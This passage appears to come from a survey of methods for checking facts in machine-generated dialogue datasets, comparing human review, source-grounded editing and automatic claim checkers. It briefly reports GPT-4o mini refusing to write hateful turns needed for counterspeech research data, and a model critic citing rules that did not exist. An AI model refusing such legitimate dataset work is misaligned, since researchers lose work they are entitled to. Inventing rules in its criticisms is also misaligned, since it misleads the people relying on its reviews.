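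Fact-checking also takes time. The pipeline was attractive because it cut the time per pair from 480 seconds to 76 or fewer, but that procedure didn't include a fact check. Tracing one statistic to its origin can take longer than that. Neither of the later projects reports how long its reviewers spent checking facts, so the time required is as unclear as the benefit. DIALOCONAN's reviewers were also supposed to change as little as possible, which could have discouraged them from removing a doubtful claim if the dialogue read well with it.

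Finally, a search may be inconclusive. If a reviewer can't find a 2021 Eurostat report on car ownership among refugees, the report may not exist, or it may be in a table that the search engine missed. The reviewer could delete the claim, replace it with something verified, or leave it in because nothing contradicts it. The reviewer could also soften the 94% to "many refugee households own no car", which is harder to disprove but no better supported. If unsupported claims count as hallucinations, the reviewer has to delete or replace the claim. But a reviewer who thinks the task is to remove false statements might reasonably keep the original figure.

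Some later projects attach documents to settle in advance which sources reviewers should use. In *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, for example, Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026) gave reviewers fact-checking articles and NGO reports and had them mark the passage that supports each reply, though reviewers can still misread a passage.

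## Checking each turn against attached documents

When each dialogue comes with attached documents, reviewers only have to check whether a passage in them supports each turn. They don't have to find their own sources, as DIALOCONAN's reviewers did. This tests faithfulness to the documents instead of factuality. Reviewers should agree more easily, and later users can repeat the check, but a supported claim can still be false if the passage is wrong.

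Suppose the makers attach a fact-checking article to the forum exchange about refugees and cars. In this made-up article, a reporter has gone through the council's accounts and found no cars, only bus passes that each refugee family receives for three months. The article also gives the date of the Refugee Convention. A reviewer might work through the dialogue like this:

1. The rumour in the first turn stays, because it is the claim that the article refutes.
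2. In the second turn, the reviewer links the date of the Convention to the sentence that gives it. The remark that the rumour is unfair is an opinion and has no link.
3. Nothing in the article supports the Eurostat figure in the fourth turn. The reviewer replaces it with the bus passes and links that passage.
4. The poster's complaint about statistics no longer fits, so the reviewer changes it to a complaint about the cost of the passes.
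5. In the last turn, the counterspeaker's job belongs to the role and stays. The remark that Eurostat's figures are free is true, but the article does not mention it, so the reviewer deletes it.

The reviewer does not have to find out whether Eurostat published such a report in 2021, but would have deleted the figure even if it had been real.

### Rewriting replies to match a passage

In an early project of this kind, *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired ten online workers to correct human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations. An audit had found that most replies in the collection went beyond their source passages. *FAITHDIAL* defines a reply as faithful if some part of the passage logically implies it.

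A worker first checked whether each of the wizard's replies contained anything the passage did not support, including opinions and feelings. If it did, the worker rewrote the reply using only facts from the passage, without copying its wording, and made sure it still responded to the other speaker. If the passage did not contain the answer, the wizard had to say it did not know and offer something from the passage instead. Workers also rewrote replies that were vague or ignored a question.

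In one conversation, the wizard claims to love surfing and to live near a hidden cove, then says that waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the Pacific. According to the passage, they occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. In the edited version, the wizard is a bot that cannot surf, and it mentions the lakes and rivers. The worker also had to change the next turn, in which the other speaker had asked where the wizard liked to surf.

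The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the other speaker's turns. The finished dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 dialogues and 50,761 turns. Workers had to pass a 20-question test to qualify, and a linguistics student then checked about ten of each worker's tasks every day.

For the final validation, three new workers compared 500 edited replies with their passages and, by majority vote, judged 94.4% of them faithful, with a sampling error of about two points either way. The workers who did the editing had judged only 20.9% of the original replies faithful. The judgments are not clear-cut, however. When three workers sorted the same 500 replies into the BEGIN categories, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75.

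The 94.4% figure applies only to the wizard's turns, about half of the total, because the other speaker is free to say anything. If that rate holds for all the edited replies, about 1,200 of them still contain something unsupported.

Dziri and colleagues also trained T5 separately on the original and the edited conversations. Human judges found unsupported material in 55.8% of its replies after training on the originals and 23.2% after training on FaithDial. The edited data clearly helped, but the model's replies still contained unsupported material about four times as often as the validated replies did. Careful review of a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on it will keep to its source passages.

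### Correcting a dialogue before it continues

FaithDial's workers received complete conversations, so changing one reply could mean that the next turn no longer fit. Another approach is to correct each part of a dialogue before the model writes the next. *Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?* (Lu, Haduong and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, called DialGen, to generate telephone calls about car accidents.

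A program picks facts at random, such as a caller's neck injury, and ChatGPT turns them into a short story. ChatGPT then writes the first part of a call between the caller and an insurance agent. A reviewer edits this part or asks for a new version, and the model continues from the corrected text. In the forum exchange, a reviewer using this method would have removed the 94% before the model wrote the poster's answer, so the poster would not have complained about it.

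The 235 finished dialogues average 46 turns, written in about eight parts. Reviewers edited 58% of the turns, deleted 20% of those the model generated, and asked for a new version of all or part of a passage about nine times per dialogue. The method can only stop errors that reviewers notice, and it is unclear how many it kept from spreading. The figures include changes made to fix tone or add missing details, and Lu and colleagues did not compare their method with correcting a finished dialogue.

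DialGen's reviewers had no documents. They compared each call with its invented scenario, which let them check details such as which part of the caller's body hurts. To notice that the agent had misstated a real insurance rule, a reviewer would have had to know the rule already.

Menini, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *First-AID*, combined DialGen's turn-by-turn correction with source documents. First-AID is a web tool that displays the documents on the left, the dialogue in the middle and the passages linked to each turn on the right. It has three modes:

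- Manual: the reviewer writes the whole dialogue from the documents and links the passages by hand.
- Pre-compiled: a model writes the whole dialogue and a program links passages to it. The reviewer then corrects both.
- Interactive: a model offers several versions of the next turn. The reviewer picks one and edits it, or writes a new one, before the model continues.

A project manager can also have a second person review a finished dialogue. IBM researchers required this second review for conversations in which people question a chatbot about a set of documents. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annotator first marks each retrieved passage as relevant or irrelevant and searches for better ones if necessary, then edits the answer to remove unsupported claims and add anything important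 that it left out.

After the second review, there remained 110 of the 127 conversations from IBM's own annotators (87%) and 173 of the 251 from outside contractors (69%). The researchers attribute much of this gap to communication, since they could answer their colleagues' questions directly but reached the contractors only through an intermediary. The IBM group also had more experience and was paid by the hour, while the contractors were paid per accepted conversation. The rejections do not measure how many conversations contained false claims, because reviewers could also reject one for being too easy for the chatbot, but they are a reason to doubt that one person's corrections are enough.

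### What experts changed

Martone and colleagues give the most detailed account of how specialists edit counterspeech with sources available. They wrote 108 hateful messages based on claims that fact-checkers had examined. They then instructed GPT-4o mini to write three two-sentence replies to each message, using only the supplied material: one from a fact-checking article, one from NGO material about stereotypes, and one from both.

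Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO operators revised the 324 replies. They checked the information against the documents, marked the passages that supported it, and made the text natural and consistent with written guidelines. Each reply had only one reviewer. The reviewers left about 40% of the replies unchanged, but the share depended heavily on who was reviewing:

| Documents | Reviewers | Replies | Changed | HTER, all replies | HTER, changed replies |
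|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking article | Fact-checkers | 108 | 45.4% | 0.215 | 0.474 |
| NGO material | NGO operators | 108 | 73.1% | 0.264 | 0.360 |
| Both | Fact-checkers | 32 | 43.8% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| Both | NGO operators | 76 | 68.4% | 0.241 | 0.352 |

The last two rows concern the same kind of draft, but NGO operators changed far more of them than fact-checkers did. The operators may have had higher standards for tone, or the fact-checkers may have accepted anything accurate. Either way, the 40% is not the share of drafts without errors.

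One published edit concerns a message claiming that even Barack Obama had said people should not pour into the country unchecked. The model's reply was that Obama had expressed concerns about immigration but had also said that securing the borders was not a full solution, followed by a sentence about recognizing what immigrants contribute to society.

The linked article confirms that the quotation is real and comes from a 2005 news conference, when Obama was a US senator from Illinois. The draft had not invented anything, but a reader could have mistaken the remark for presidential policy, so the reviewer began the reply with "When Senator of Illinois, in 2005". The reviewer also simplified the wording and deleted the last sentence, which did not fit the fact-checkers' guidelines.

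The added context is useful, although "Senator of Illinois" is slightly less precise than the source because Obama had also served in the Illinois state senate. Adding this context took about six of the word edits in this reply, while deleting the final sentence took 24. As in the earlier counterspeech projects, HTER mostly reflects edits that have little to do with accuracy.

Martone and colleagues do not count factual and stylistic edits separately, and their other measures mostly concern style. Reviewers split long sentences and often removed "claim" and "false" from the fact-checking replies and "important" and "recognize" from the NGO replies. In replies based on both kinds of document, reviewers tended to insert material from the fact-checking article, which is some evidence that they added facts.

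Six other people then compared 78 heavily edited replies with the original drafts. When asked which version gave more precise and exhaustive information, they chose the edited one in 64 of 99 judgments. This is the study's closest measure of whether the edits made the replies more accurate, but a reply can be precise and exhaustive and still contain an error. The judges often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.21.

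### Why the fastest mode differed

Bonaldi and colleagues used First-AID on a larger scale for CATCH-ME. Over 18 months, 23 experts helped produce 2,015 dialogues, with 12,298 turns, in English, Italian, Maltese, Polish and Spanish. Every dialogue has at least one fact-checking article attached, and some also have an NGO report. Reviewers had to link each of the counterspeaker's factual replies to passages containing all the relevant information. Replies that weren't factual, such as asking where the poster heard something, needed no passage.

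Menini and colleagues had earlier tried the three modes with 50 experts, who had a ten-minute tutorial and 20 minutes of practice with each. The interactive mode was fastest in that trial, but the pre-compiled mode was fastest in CATCH-ME:

| Mode | First-AID: seconds per dialogue | First-AID: turns per dialogue | First-AID: seconds per turn | CATCH-ME: seconds per turn | CATCH-ME: seconds per turn, one document | CATCH-ME: HTER |
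|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,006 | 4.7 | 212 | 236 | 179 | – |
| Pre-compiled | 825 | 6.3 | 132 | 96 | 105 | 0.309 |
| Interactive | 479 | 4.0 | 120 | 165 | 170 | 0.419 |

The CATCH-ME figures leave out dialogues that a program had translated from English, which needed much heavier editing.

In the First-AID trial, an interactive dialogue took 42% less time than a pre-compiled one, but it was also much shorter, so the time saved per turn was only about 9%. The pre-compiled dialogues also had more evidence to check, with about 11 linked passages each, compared with about four for the interactive ones. The interactive mode still produced more words per minute because its turns were longer.

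In CATCH-ME, the interactive mode also used a weaker model. GPT-4o mini wrote the pre-compiled dialogues, but it often refused to write hateful turns when asked for one turn at a time. The researchers therefore trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,108 dialogues they had already collected. Its drafts scored 10.3 on a measure of repeated phrases, compared with 4.8 for the pre-compiled drafts, so reviewers had more to rewrite. Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that a model also repeats itself less when it can plan a whole dialogue in advance.

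Experience may also have contributed. From the short trial to CATCH-ME's one-document dialogues, the time per turn fell by about a sixth for manual writing and a fifth for pre-compiled dialogues, as expected with practice. Only the interactive mode became slower, which suggests that the change of model was the cause. This comparison is rough because the languages and the mix of reviewers may have differed.

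The overall CATCH-ME average probably overstates how slow manual writing was. Manual writing took 516 seconds per turn with two documents, but the way the averages combine implies that this figure comes from only one language. With one document, the interactive mode was only nine seconds per turn faster than manual writing.

Differences between languages were larger than those between modes. A turn took 286 seconds in English and 68 in Italian, and the HTER ranged from 0.11 in Spanish to 0.56 in Polish. Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that the drafts were worse in Polish and Maltese, for which models have less training text, but that cannot explain why English was slowest. They also mention repetitive drafts. Alternatively, some teams may have reviewed more carefully than others, in which case the faster teams were not necessarily more efficient.

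These times don't include preparing the documents. Martone and colleagues' reviewers spent 44 hours on the 324 replies, or about eight minutes each. Before that, writing the guidelines, collecting the documents and composing the messages took about five person-months, or roughly 800 hours at 160 hours a month. The researchers retrieved 8,920 fact-checking articles, kept those from organizations that had signed an international code of principles, and read 2,398 entries by hand to find 427 suitable ones. A later project can reuse such a collection, as CATCH-ME did, but a team starting on a new subject will probably spend far more time on sources than on review.

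Checking can take much less time when the source is short. In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), five doctoral students checked 5,910 machine-written outlines of mathematics lessons and discarded those that referred to material missing from the prompt. Each student spent about 20 hours, or around a minute per outline if each outline had one reader. A model then wrote the final dialogues from the approved outlines, so this check could not catch anything invented at that stage.

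### How much documents improve the drafts

Documents can help before a reviewer sees the text, because the model can write from them. Bonaldi and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 8B reply to the hateful turns in 400 of the CATCH-ME dialogues. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the replies from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the passages that the experts had linked, and for relevance to the previous turn:

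| What the model received | Faithfulness to the experts' passages | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue only | 2.70 | 4.71 |
| The dialogue and the experts' passages | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| The dialogue and five passages found by a search program | 3.14 | 4.51 |

A reply with a low score could still be true. The passages clearly kept the model closer to the evidence, but they also made its replies slightly less relevant.

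The third row is closer to what a dataset maker would get without an expert to pick the passages. The same replies scored 4.50 when GPT-4.1 mini compared them with the passages the search program had found. The replies matched those passages well, but the passages were often the wrong ones. Even the best search program had a correct passage among its first ten results for only 59.5% of the hateful turns. A reviewer who sees only the retrieved passage could approve a reply based on the wrong source without noticing that a better one would change the answer.

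These scores are for new replies by one model, so they do not measure how many unsupported claims remain in CATCH-ME itself. Bonaldi and colleagues do not report a validation like FaithDial's, in which new reviewers judged a sample of the finished replies.

### Where the method fails

A reviewer who follows the instructions will still approve a false claim if the document contains it. Using only fact-checking articles from signatories of the code should make this less common. The NGO material had no equivalent standard. Martone and colleagues searched for it by hand on the websites of organizations that oppose stereotypes, and their list of sites also includes Medium, a platform where anyone can publish. Writers refuting a myth may also choose the evidence that suits them, and a reply faithful to the document would repeat that selection.

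An accurate document can go out of date. One article that met the selection criteria is a 2016 piece by the British fact-checkers Full Fact on whether women earn less than men. A reply that quoted its pay figures today would match the source, but the figures would be ten years old. The instructions for choosing articles give "Net migration is the highest it's ever been" as another example of a claim that may be true but misused. That claim can stop being true within a year. The Obama edit suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the year in the reply so that it remains accurate as a statement about that year. Reviewers would have to do this routinely, even for figures that look current to them.

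The method also removes true claims. In a sample of 45 FaithDial dialogues, 48% contained a question that the passage could not answer. Half of the replies admitting ignorance were to factual questions about the topic, and an encyclopedia could presumably have answered many of them. Admitting ignorance this often may be acceptable for training a cautious assistant, but a counterspeaker who does so will not persuade many people.

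Using longer documents and letting reviewers add sources both reduce the problem. IBM's annotators could search for more passages while creating a conversation, but the second reviewers could not attach any. If a true claim lacked a source at that stage, they could only cut it, leave it unsupported or reject the conversation.

Finally, the draft can influence the reviewer. In CATCH-ME, the repetition score after editing was 2.5 for manual dialogues, 4.3 for pre-compiled ones and 7.9 for interactive ones. Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that drafts bias reviewers toward particular words. In the First-AID trial, experts praised the manual mode for not introducing "biases beforehand", although they found it laborious. This evidence concerns wording. None of these projects measured whether reviewers also accept facts from a draft that they would not have written themselves, but it seems likely,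 since a reviewer who sees a fluent claim with a passage beside it has little reason to read the rest of the document.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) describes a way to limit this influence. Reviewers judged each claim themselves, using the quarter of the source sentences most similar to it, up to a length limit. They saw a model's verdict only if they sought one in a difficult case.

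Highlighting by similarity can also fail, because the sentence that matters may not resemble the claim. In the Obama article, the sentence about securing the borders is most like the draft, but the year and the office are in another sentence. A reviewer who read only the closest match would have had no reason to add them.

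## Automatic fact checks before and alongside human review

Software can do some of the slowest parts of a reviewer's work, such as finding the factual claims in a dialogue and searching for sources. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a program splits a text into claims, writes search queries, collects evidence and judges each claim. For a dialogue dataset, the program also has to set aside statements that are part of a fictional role, work out what pronouns refer to, and handle the claims that fail.

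### One turn, step by step

Suppose the counterspeaker's fourth turn in the forum exchange had been, "I see these families every week. Eurostat is the EU's statistical office, and it reported in 2021 that 94% of them own no car."

| Step | Correct result | An error that can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out checkable statements | Keep the sentence about Eurostat and set aside the weekly contact with families, which belongs to the role | The program searches for evidence of the counterspeaker's job |
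| Split them into atomic claims | "Eurostat is the EU's statistical office" and "it reported in 2021 that 94% of them own no car" | "94% of them own no car" becomes a separate claim and loses its source and year |
| Restore what pronouns refer to | "Eurostat reported in 2021 that 94% of refugee households own no car" | "Them" becomes "households in the town", because the poster has just mentioned the town |
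| Search for evidence | Look for Eurostat's figures on refugees and cars | The search returns a figure for all households in the EU |
| Give a verdict | No source supports the claim | The program calls the claim false only because the search found nothing |
| Rewrite, or pass to a person | A reviewer receives the claim and the search results | A model replaces 94% with the figure for all households |

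An early error affects every later step. If the program wrongly replaces "them" with "households in the town", even a perfect search will lead to a verdict on a claim the counterspeaker never made.

### Finding the claims and restoring their context

Programs that extract claims from conversations vary widely in how many they find. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) ran two extraction methods on the same 3,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Both methods used GPT-4.1, but one found 31,108 claims and the other 90,797.

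They also tested two prompts for selecting claims worth checking, using 200 claims that people had labelled. One prompt selected about 90% of the claims people considered worth checking, but 24–39% of its selections were claims people would have skipped. The other made somewhat fewer unnecessary selections but missed 43–50% of the claims worth checking. The first is better before a release because a reviewer can dismiss an obvious claim in seconds but won't see one the program has dropped.

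Automatic checks should not skip fiction altogether. In creative writing tasks, 41% or 58% of ChatGPT's responses contained a claim worth checking, depending on the extraction method. When one user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, the response cited a "Torture Act" that does not exist. Programs can also extract too much. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a program that assumes every statement is verifiable may extract examples and hypotheticals. According to *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), models also mistake rousing rhetoric for factual claims when they work from a transcript of speech. For counterspeech, the program also needs a rule to ignore the poster's deliberate rumour.

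There may be no single right way to split a text into checkable pieces. When six annotators divided medical text for *MedSNIP* (2026), agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An alternative is to judge whole sentences and reject any that contain an unsupported part, but the reviewer then has to find that part.

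Pronouns make claims in dialogue harder to check. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) found pronouns in 42.1% of the claims in DialFact, a dataset for testing fact-checking in conversation. When they replaced the pronouns with the names they referred to, the search program ranked the right evidence first for 55.5% of claims, up from 53.5%. But the accuracy of the final verdicts fell from 34.9% to 34.1%, because a wrong replacement changes the claim.

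Their remedy is to compare the rewritten claim with the original and its context, and to keep the rewrite only if it passes a test:

score = 0.4 × e + 0.2 × s + 0.4 × (1 − c)

- e is the probability that each version implies the other. The program estimates both directions and takes the lower value.
- s is the similarity between the two versions.
- c is the probability that they contradict each other, taking the higher value of the two directions.

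The program uses the rewrite if the score is at least 0.7 and otherwise keeps the original. With made-up values, replacing "them" with "refugee households" might give e = 0.8, s = 0.9 and c = 0.05, for a score of 0.88. "Households in the town" might give e = 0.1, s = 0.9 and c = 0.3, for a score of 0.50, so the program would reject it. Similarity alone would not have separated the two, since s is 0.9 for both.

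With this test, accuracy rose to 35.5%, hardly better than picking one of the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) at random. When Park and Zubiaga supplied the correct evidence instead of relying on a search, accuracy was 63.8%. The gap suggests that finding the right evidence matters far more than fixing pronouns, although they made the task harder than necessary by allowing only one retrieved passage per claim.

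The wording of the search query also affects how well automatic checks detect hallucinations. Xu and colleagues trained a model to write a separate query for each claim. When they used the claims themselves as queries instead, the detection score fell by 4.8 points.

Two systems with the same evidence may still count the result differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as free of hallucination if they could not verify it, whereas the DeepFact test described below counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. The Eurostat claim would probably pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

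### From snippets to whole documents

Much of this work goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which measures the share of a text's atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source supports:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The second assumption doesn't suit counterspeech well. The example turn would score 50%, because the correct description of Eurostat counts as much as the invented statistic. The score also doesn't account for omissions, so a model can raise it by writing vaguer dialogues with fewer facts.

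SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and checked claims against Google search results. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a model reasons in several steps about whether the results support a claim, then labels the claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant.

SAFE reads only the short snippets on a search results page, which may be out of date or lack context found on the full page. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models answering questions about sports gave outdated answers in 53 of 262 cases (20.2%) when they relied on snippets alone, compared with one of 48 (2.1%) when they cited a page they had opened. The models may have opened pages for easier questions, which could explain some of the difference. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation errors in research agents, has a separate error label for snippets that lose necessary context.

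Newer checkers research a claim in several steps. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFact-Eval, a checker for long research reports. It first reads the whole report to establish what a claim means. It then searches broadly, summarises the documents it finds, and queries each one for details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again.

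Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims, using GPT-4.1 in each. DeepFact-Eval reached an accuracy of 83.4%, or 27.5 points more than SAFE. The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall for supported claims, and from these it is possible to work out roughly how many unsupported claims each system caught:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims caught (calculated) | Cost per claim |
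|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 1% | about 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | about 75% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 11% | about 56% | $0.21 |

DeepFact-Eval caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than SAFE, so its advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. SAFE tends to reject a claim whenever its search fails, so it catches many errors but also rejects most true statements. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepts almost any claim related to the topic.

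Huang and colleagues describe checking claims in groups as a large saving for a small loss of accuracy. The loss is more serious for a dataset maker, because grouping raises the share of unsupported claims missed from about 25% to 44%. Using a stronger model seems a better way to improve the results. With GPT-5, the full version reached 87.2% accuracy and, by the same calculation, caught about 80% of unsupported claims.

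These results may make DeepFact-Eval look better than it is, because Huang and colleagues had experts revise the test's labels after seeing verdicts and evidence from earlier checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval. However, it also agreed with the existing labels for 84.6% of claims in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, two collections made by other researchers. The claims in Huang's test came from research reports. They are harder to check than most remarks in a chat, but contain less role-play fiction and fewer ambiguous pronouns.

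### Checking a dialogue against a patient record

Few projects measure how well their automatic checks work on generated dialogues. *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. It generated 4,414 conversations among ambulance crews, patients and bystanders from real patient care reports.

A Qwen model first plans each conversation, then writes it and finally makes it sound more natural. At each stage, an extractor lists the medical concepts, such as symptoms and drugs, in the record and in the draft, and a checker compares the two lists. The checker treats two concepts as the same if their wording is identical or a medical language model rates them as similar enough. Qwen must revise any draft that leaves out a concept from the record or includes one with no match there. The plan and the first draft cannot move to the next stage until the checker finds no errors, but the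 final stage stops after five attempts.

Ge and colleagues checked 43 scenarios by hand, one for each diagnosis, and measured the parts of the system separately. Precision is the share of a component's output that was right, and recall is the share of what it should have produced that it did produce:

| Component | What the researchers compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Concepts it found with those people marked | 74.3% | 62.3% |
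| Generator | Concepts in a plan written in one pass with those in the record | 98.4% | 71.7% |
| Checker, invented concepts | Its warnings with errors the researchers had planted | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| Checker, missing concepts | Its warnings with errors the researchers had planted | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Style checker | Its criticisms with the written rules | 77.0% | – |

The generator rarely invented a concept, but it left out more than a quarter of those in the record. The checker depends on the extractor, which was the weakest part.

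The checker's 86% recall probably overstates the share of invented facts it would catch in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in a list of concepts that the extractor had already found. The extractor misses 38% of concepts in general. If it misses invented concepts at the same rate, and the checker flags 86% of the rest, the two together catch only about 54%.

Its precision would probably also be lower in ordinary use. Each test contained ten invented concepts, so the figures imply that the checker flagged between eight and nine of them and raised about two false alarms. If a real draft had one invented concept and the checker still raised two false alarms, only about 30% of its warnings would be right. False alarms can do harm because the model has to keep revising until the warning disappears, and it may delete a correct detail to clear it.

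The finished dialogues included more of the record's concepts than the one-pass plans had, but a larger share of their own concepts had no match in the record. Measured against hand-marked concepts, the dialogues had a recall of 82.8% and a precision of 91.1%. The plan results aren't directly comparable because the researchers gave the model a correct list of concepts in that test, but the later stages may also have added details that the checker missed. Some of those details were probably reasonable inferences, since an ambulance professional judged that the record supported 99.2% of the utterances, either directly or by inference.

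Ge and colleagues also ran the system without the checkers and found that the checkers improved factual precision and recall. But the evaluation used the same kind of extractor as the checker, so both missed any concepts that extractor cannot recognise. The checker also cannot detect errors in the patient record itself.

*MedSynth* (Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler check for its 10,035 pairs of medical notes and dialogues. GPT-4o wrote a note for an invented patient and turned it into a conversation between doctor and patient. A second GPT-4o agent, the Dialogue Polisher, then added small talk and checked that the dialogue included everything in the note.

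The researchers say this check is meant to reduce hallucination, but as they describe it, it looks for omissions. A dialogue that included every item in the note would pass even if the doctor also mentioned a drug that was not in the note. Invented facts could also appear in the small talk. GPT-4o wrote the note too, so a dialogue can match it perfectly and still be medically wrong. An earlier agent checked the scenarios for medical accuracy, but that agent was also GPT-4o.

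Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues do not report an error rate for the dialogues, and they warn that the method does not guarantee medical correctness. They mostly evaluated the dataset by training models on it and having a jury of three models compare the results. This evaluation shows whether the data is useful for training, but not whether its statements are true.

### True claims that look invented

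Patient records and medical notes suit this kind of check because they should contain everything that matters about the case. In most dialogues, speakers also mention general facts that aren't in any attached document, and a check that only tests for grounding will flag them.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) provides the best evidence of how many such flags are false alarms. Researchers at NashNova gave 230 financial questions to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, then split the answers into atomic claims. For each claim, an auditing program first looked for support in the material the system had retrieved or calculated while answering. It then checked whether the claim was true, using outside sources where necessary. The researchers counted a claim as hallucinated only if it had no support in the retrieved material and outside evidence contradicted it.

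Counting every ungrounded claim as a hallucination would have been wrong for between 42.7% and 91.5% of the flagged claims, depending on the system, because those claims turned out to be true. For instance, GPT-6 Astra correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand, but that definition was not in anything it had retrieved.

The share of false alarms was highest for GPT-6 Astra and lowest for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a program called Pi. A plausible reason is that stronger models are more often right when they answer from what they learned in training, so a strict grounding check may become less useful as models improve. The percentages should not carry over to counterspeech, because they come from answers to financial questions and depend heavily on how much each system searched.

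Most of the remaining flagged claims for these two systems were unverified, meaning the auditor could neither confirm nor refute them. NashNova does not call these hallucinations, but they would count as hallucinations under the wider definition used here.

Grounding can also hide a false claim. A DeepSeek system answered a question about the book *The Intelligent Investor* by stating that inflation averaged roughly 3% from 1915 to 1970. It found this figure in someone's reading notes, so the claim was grounded, but the book gives about 2.5% for that period.

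The auditor seems fairly reliable. It agreed with the experts' final judgments on 92.3% of the sampled claims for grounding and 91.6% for truth, about as often as two experts agreed with each other. It used an inexpensive model, so a dataset maker could probably afford to run both checks instead of treating every unsourced claim as an error.

### When the checker shares the writer's gaps

The easiest check to set up is to ask the model that wrote a dialogue whether the dialogue's facts are right. Xu and colleagues object that such a check may inherit the model's biases and gaps in knowledge. A second copy of the model may well pass the 94% for the same reason that the first copy wrote it. Other models from the same family probably have many of the same gaps because they tend to share training data and methods.

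A model acting as judge might also favor text from its own model family. In the financial test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored the answers and powered four of the 18 systems. When the researchers rescored 100 questions with a model from an unrelated family, the DeepSeek systems' advantage changed by only 0.11 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.63. This is good evidence against favoritism in that test, but weaker evidence against shared factual mistakes, because two judges that had learned the same false claim would also agree.

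Choosing judges from different model families is not enough either, because they can make the same mistake. Ge and colleagues had a Qwen and a Llama model judge dialogues that a Qwen model had written using several methods. For one method, the model judges rated 78.5% of the utterances realistic, while the human expert rated only 35.4% realistic. That gap concerns style rather than invented facts.

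Outside evidence seems to matter more than the choice of model family. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three checking agents audited one another by comparing the evidence behind their verdicts. In every pairing, the verdicts after the audit were more accurate than the audited agent's original ones. Although all three agents were built on OpenAI models, they had searched differently and found different documents. However, the false claims in this test were real sentences that the researchers had altered, so the test does not show whether a checker would catch a misconception it shares with the model that wrote the text.

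Using a checker from a different model family than the one that wrote the dialogue is still a sensible precaution, and it takes little extra effort. But a checker from the same family that reads the relevant document is probably more useful than one from another family that answers from memory.

### Dividing the work

The results favor using software to find claims and collect evidence, and leaving decisions about doubtful claims to people. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 factual claims, of which 100 are unsupported, and the checkers perform as they did in the DeepFact test:

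| Checker | Claims flagged | Rightly flagged | Unsupported claims missed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | about 615 | 80 | 20 | negligible |
| DeepFact-Eval | about 180 | 75 | 25 | $1,160 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | about 155 | 56 | 44 | $210 |

With SAFE, reviewers would still have to check more than half of the claims, and seven out of eight flags would be wrong, so reviewers might soon stop taking them seriously. DeepFact-Eval would leave fewer than a fifth of the claims to check, and it probably costs little compared with several minutes of an expert's time per claim.

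More than half of the program's flags would still be wrong, so it should not delete or rewrite flagged claims by itself. Reviewers need to see the passages it found as well as its verdict. Seeing the passages also seems to make reviewers more accurate, since experts in the DeepFact study were far more accurate when auditing a program's evidence than when checking alone.

A person should make the corrections too, because changing one turn may require changing the next, and an automatic critic can be confidently wrong. Ge and colleagues found that 15.8% of their style checker's mistaken criticisms cited rules that did not exist.

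The 25 unsupported claims that DeepFact-Eval missed would be among about 820 that had passed. A reviewer who looks only at flagged claims will not find them, so someone also has to read a random sample of the claims that passed. It also makes sense to read whole dialogues where the flags cluster. In the financial test, the worst-affected 10% of questions accounted for 38% to 93% of the false or unverified claims, depending on the system. If errors in generated dialogues are similarly concentrated, reading a few of these dialogues may find more errors than checking the same number of claims scattered across the dataset.

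## How often human checkers are wrong

If software collects the evidence and people decide the doubtful cases, the dataset's accuracy depends on how often those people are right. Most papers report only how often their reviewers agreed with one another. Their accuracy is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answers in advance.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 claims, 20 of which are false. Both reject the same 10 false claims and approve everything else. Their kappa is 1, the highest possible score, yet half of the false claims remain in the data. Two reviewers could easily both approve the invented Eurostat figure, since a claim that sounds plausible to one reviewer will probably sound plausible to another.

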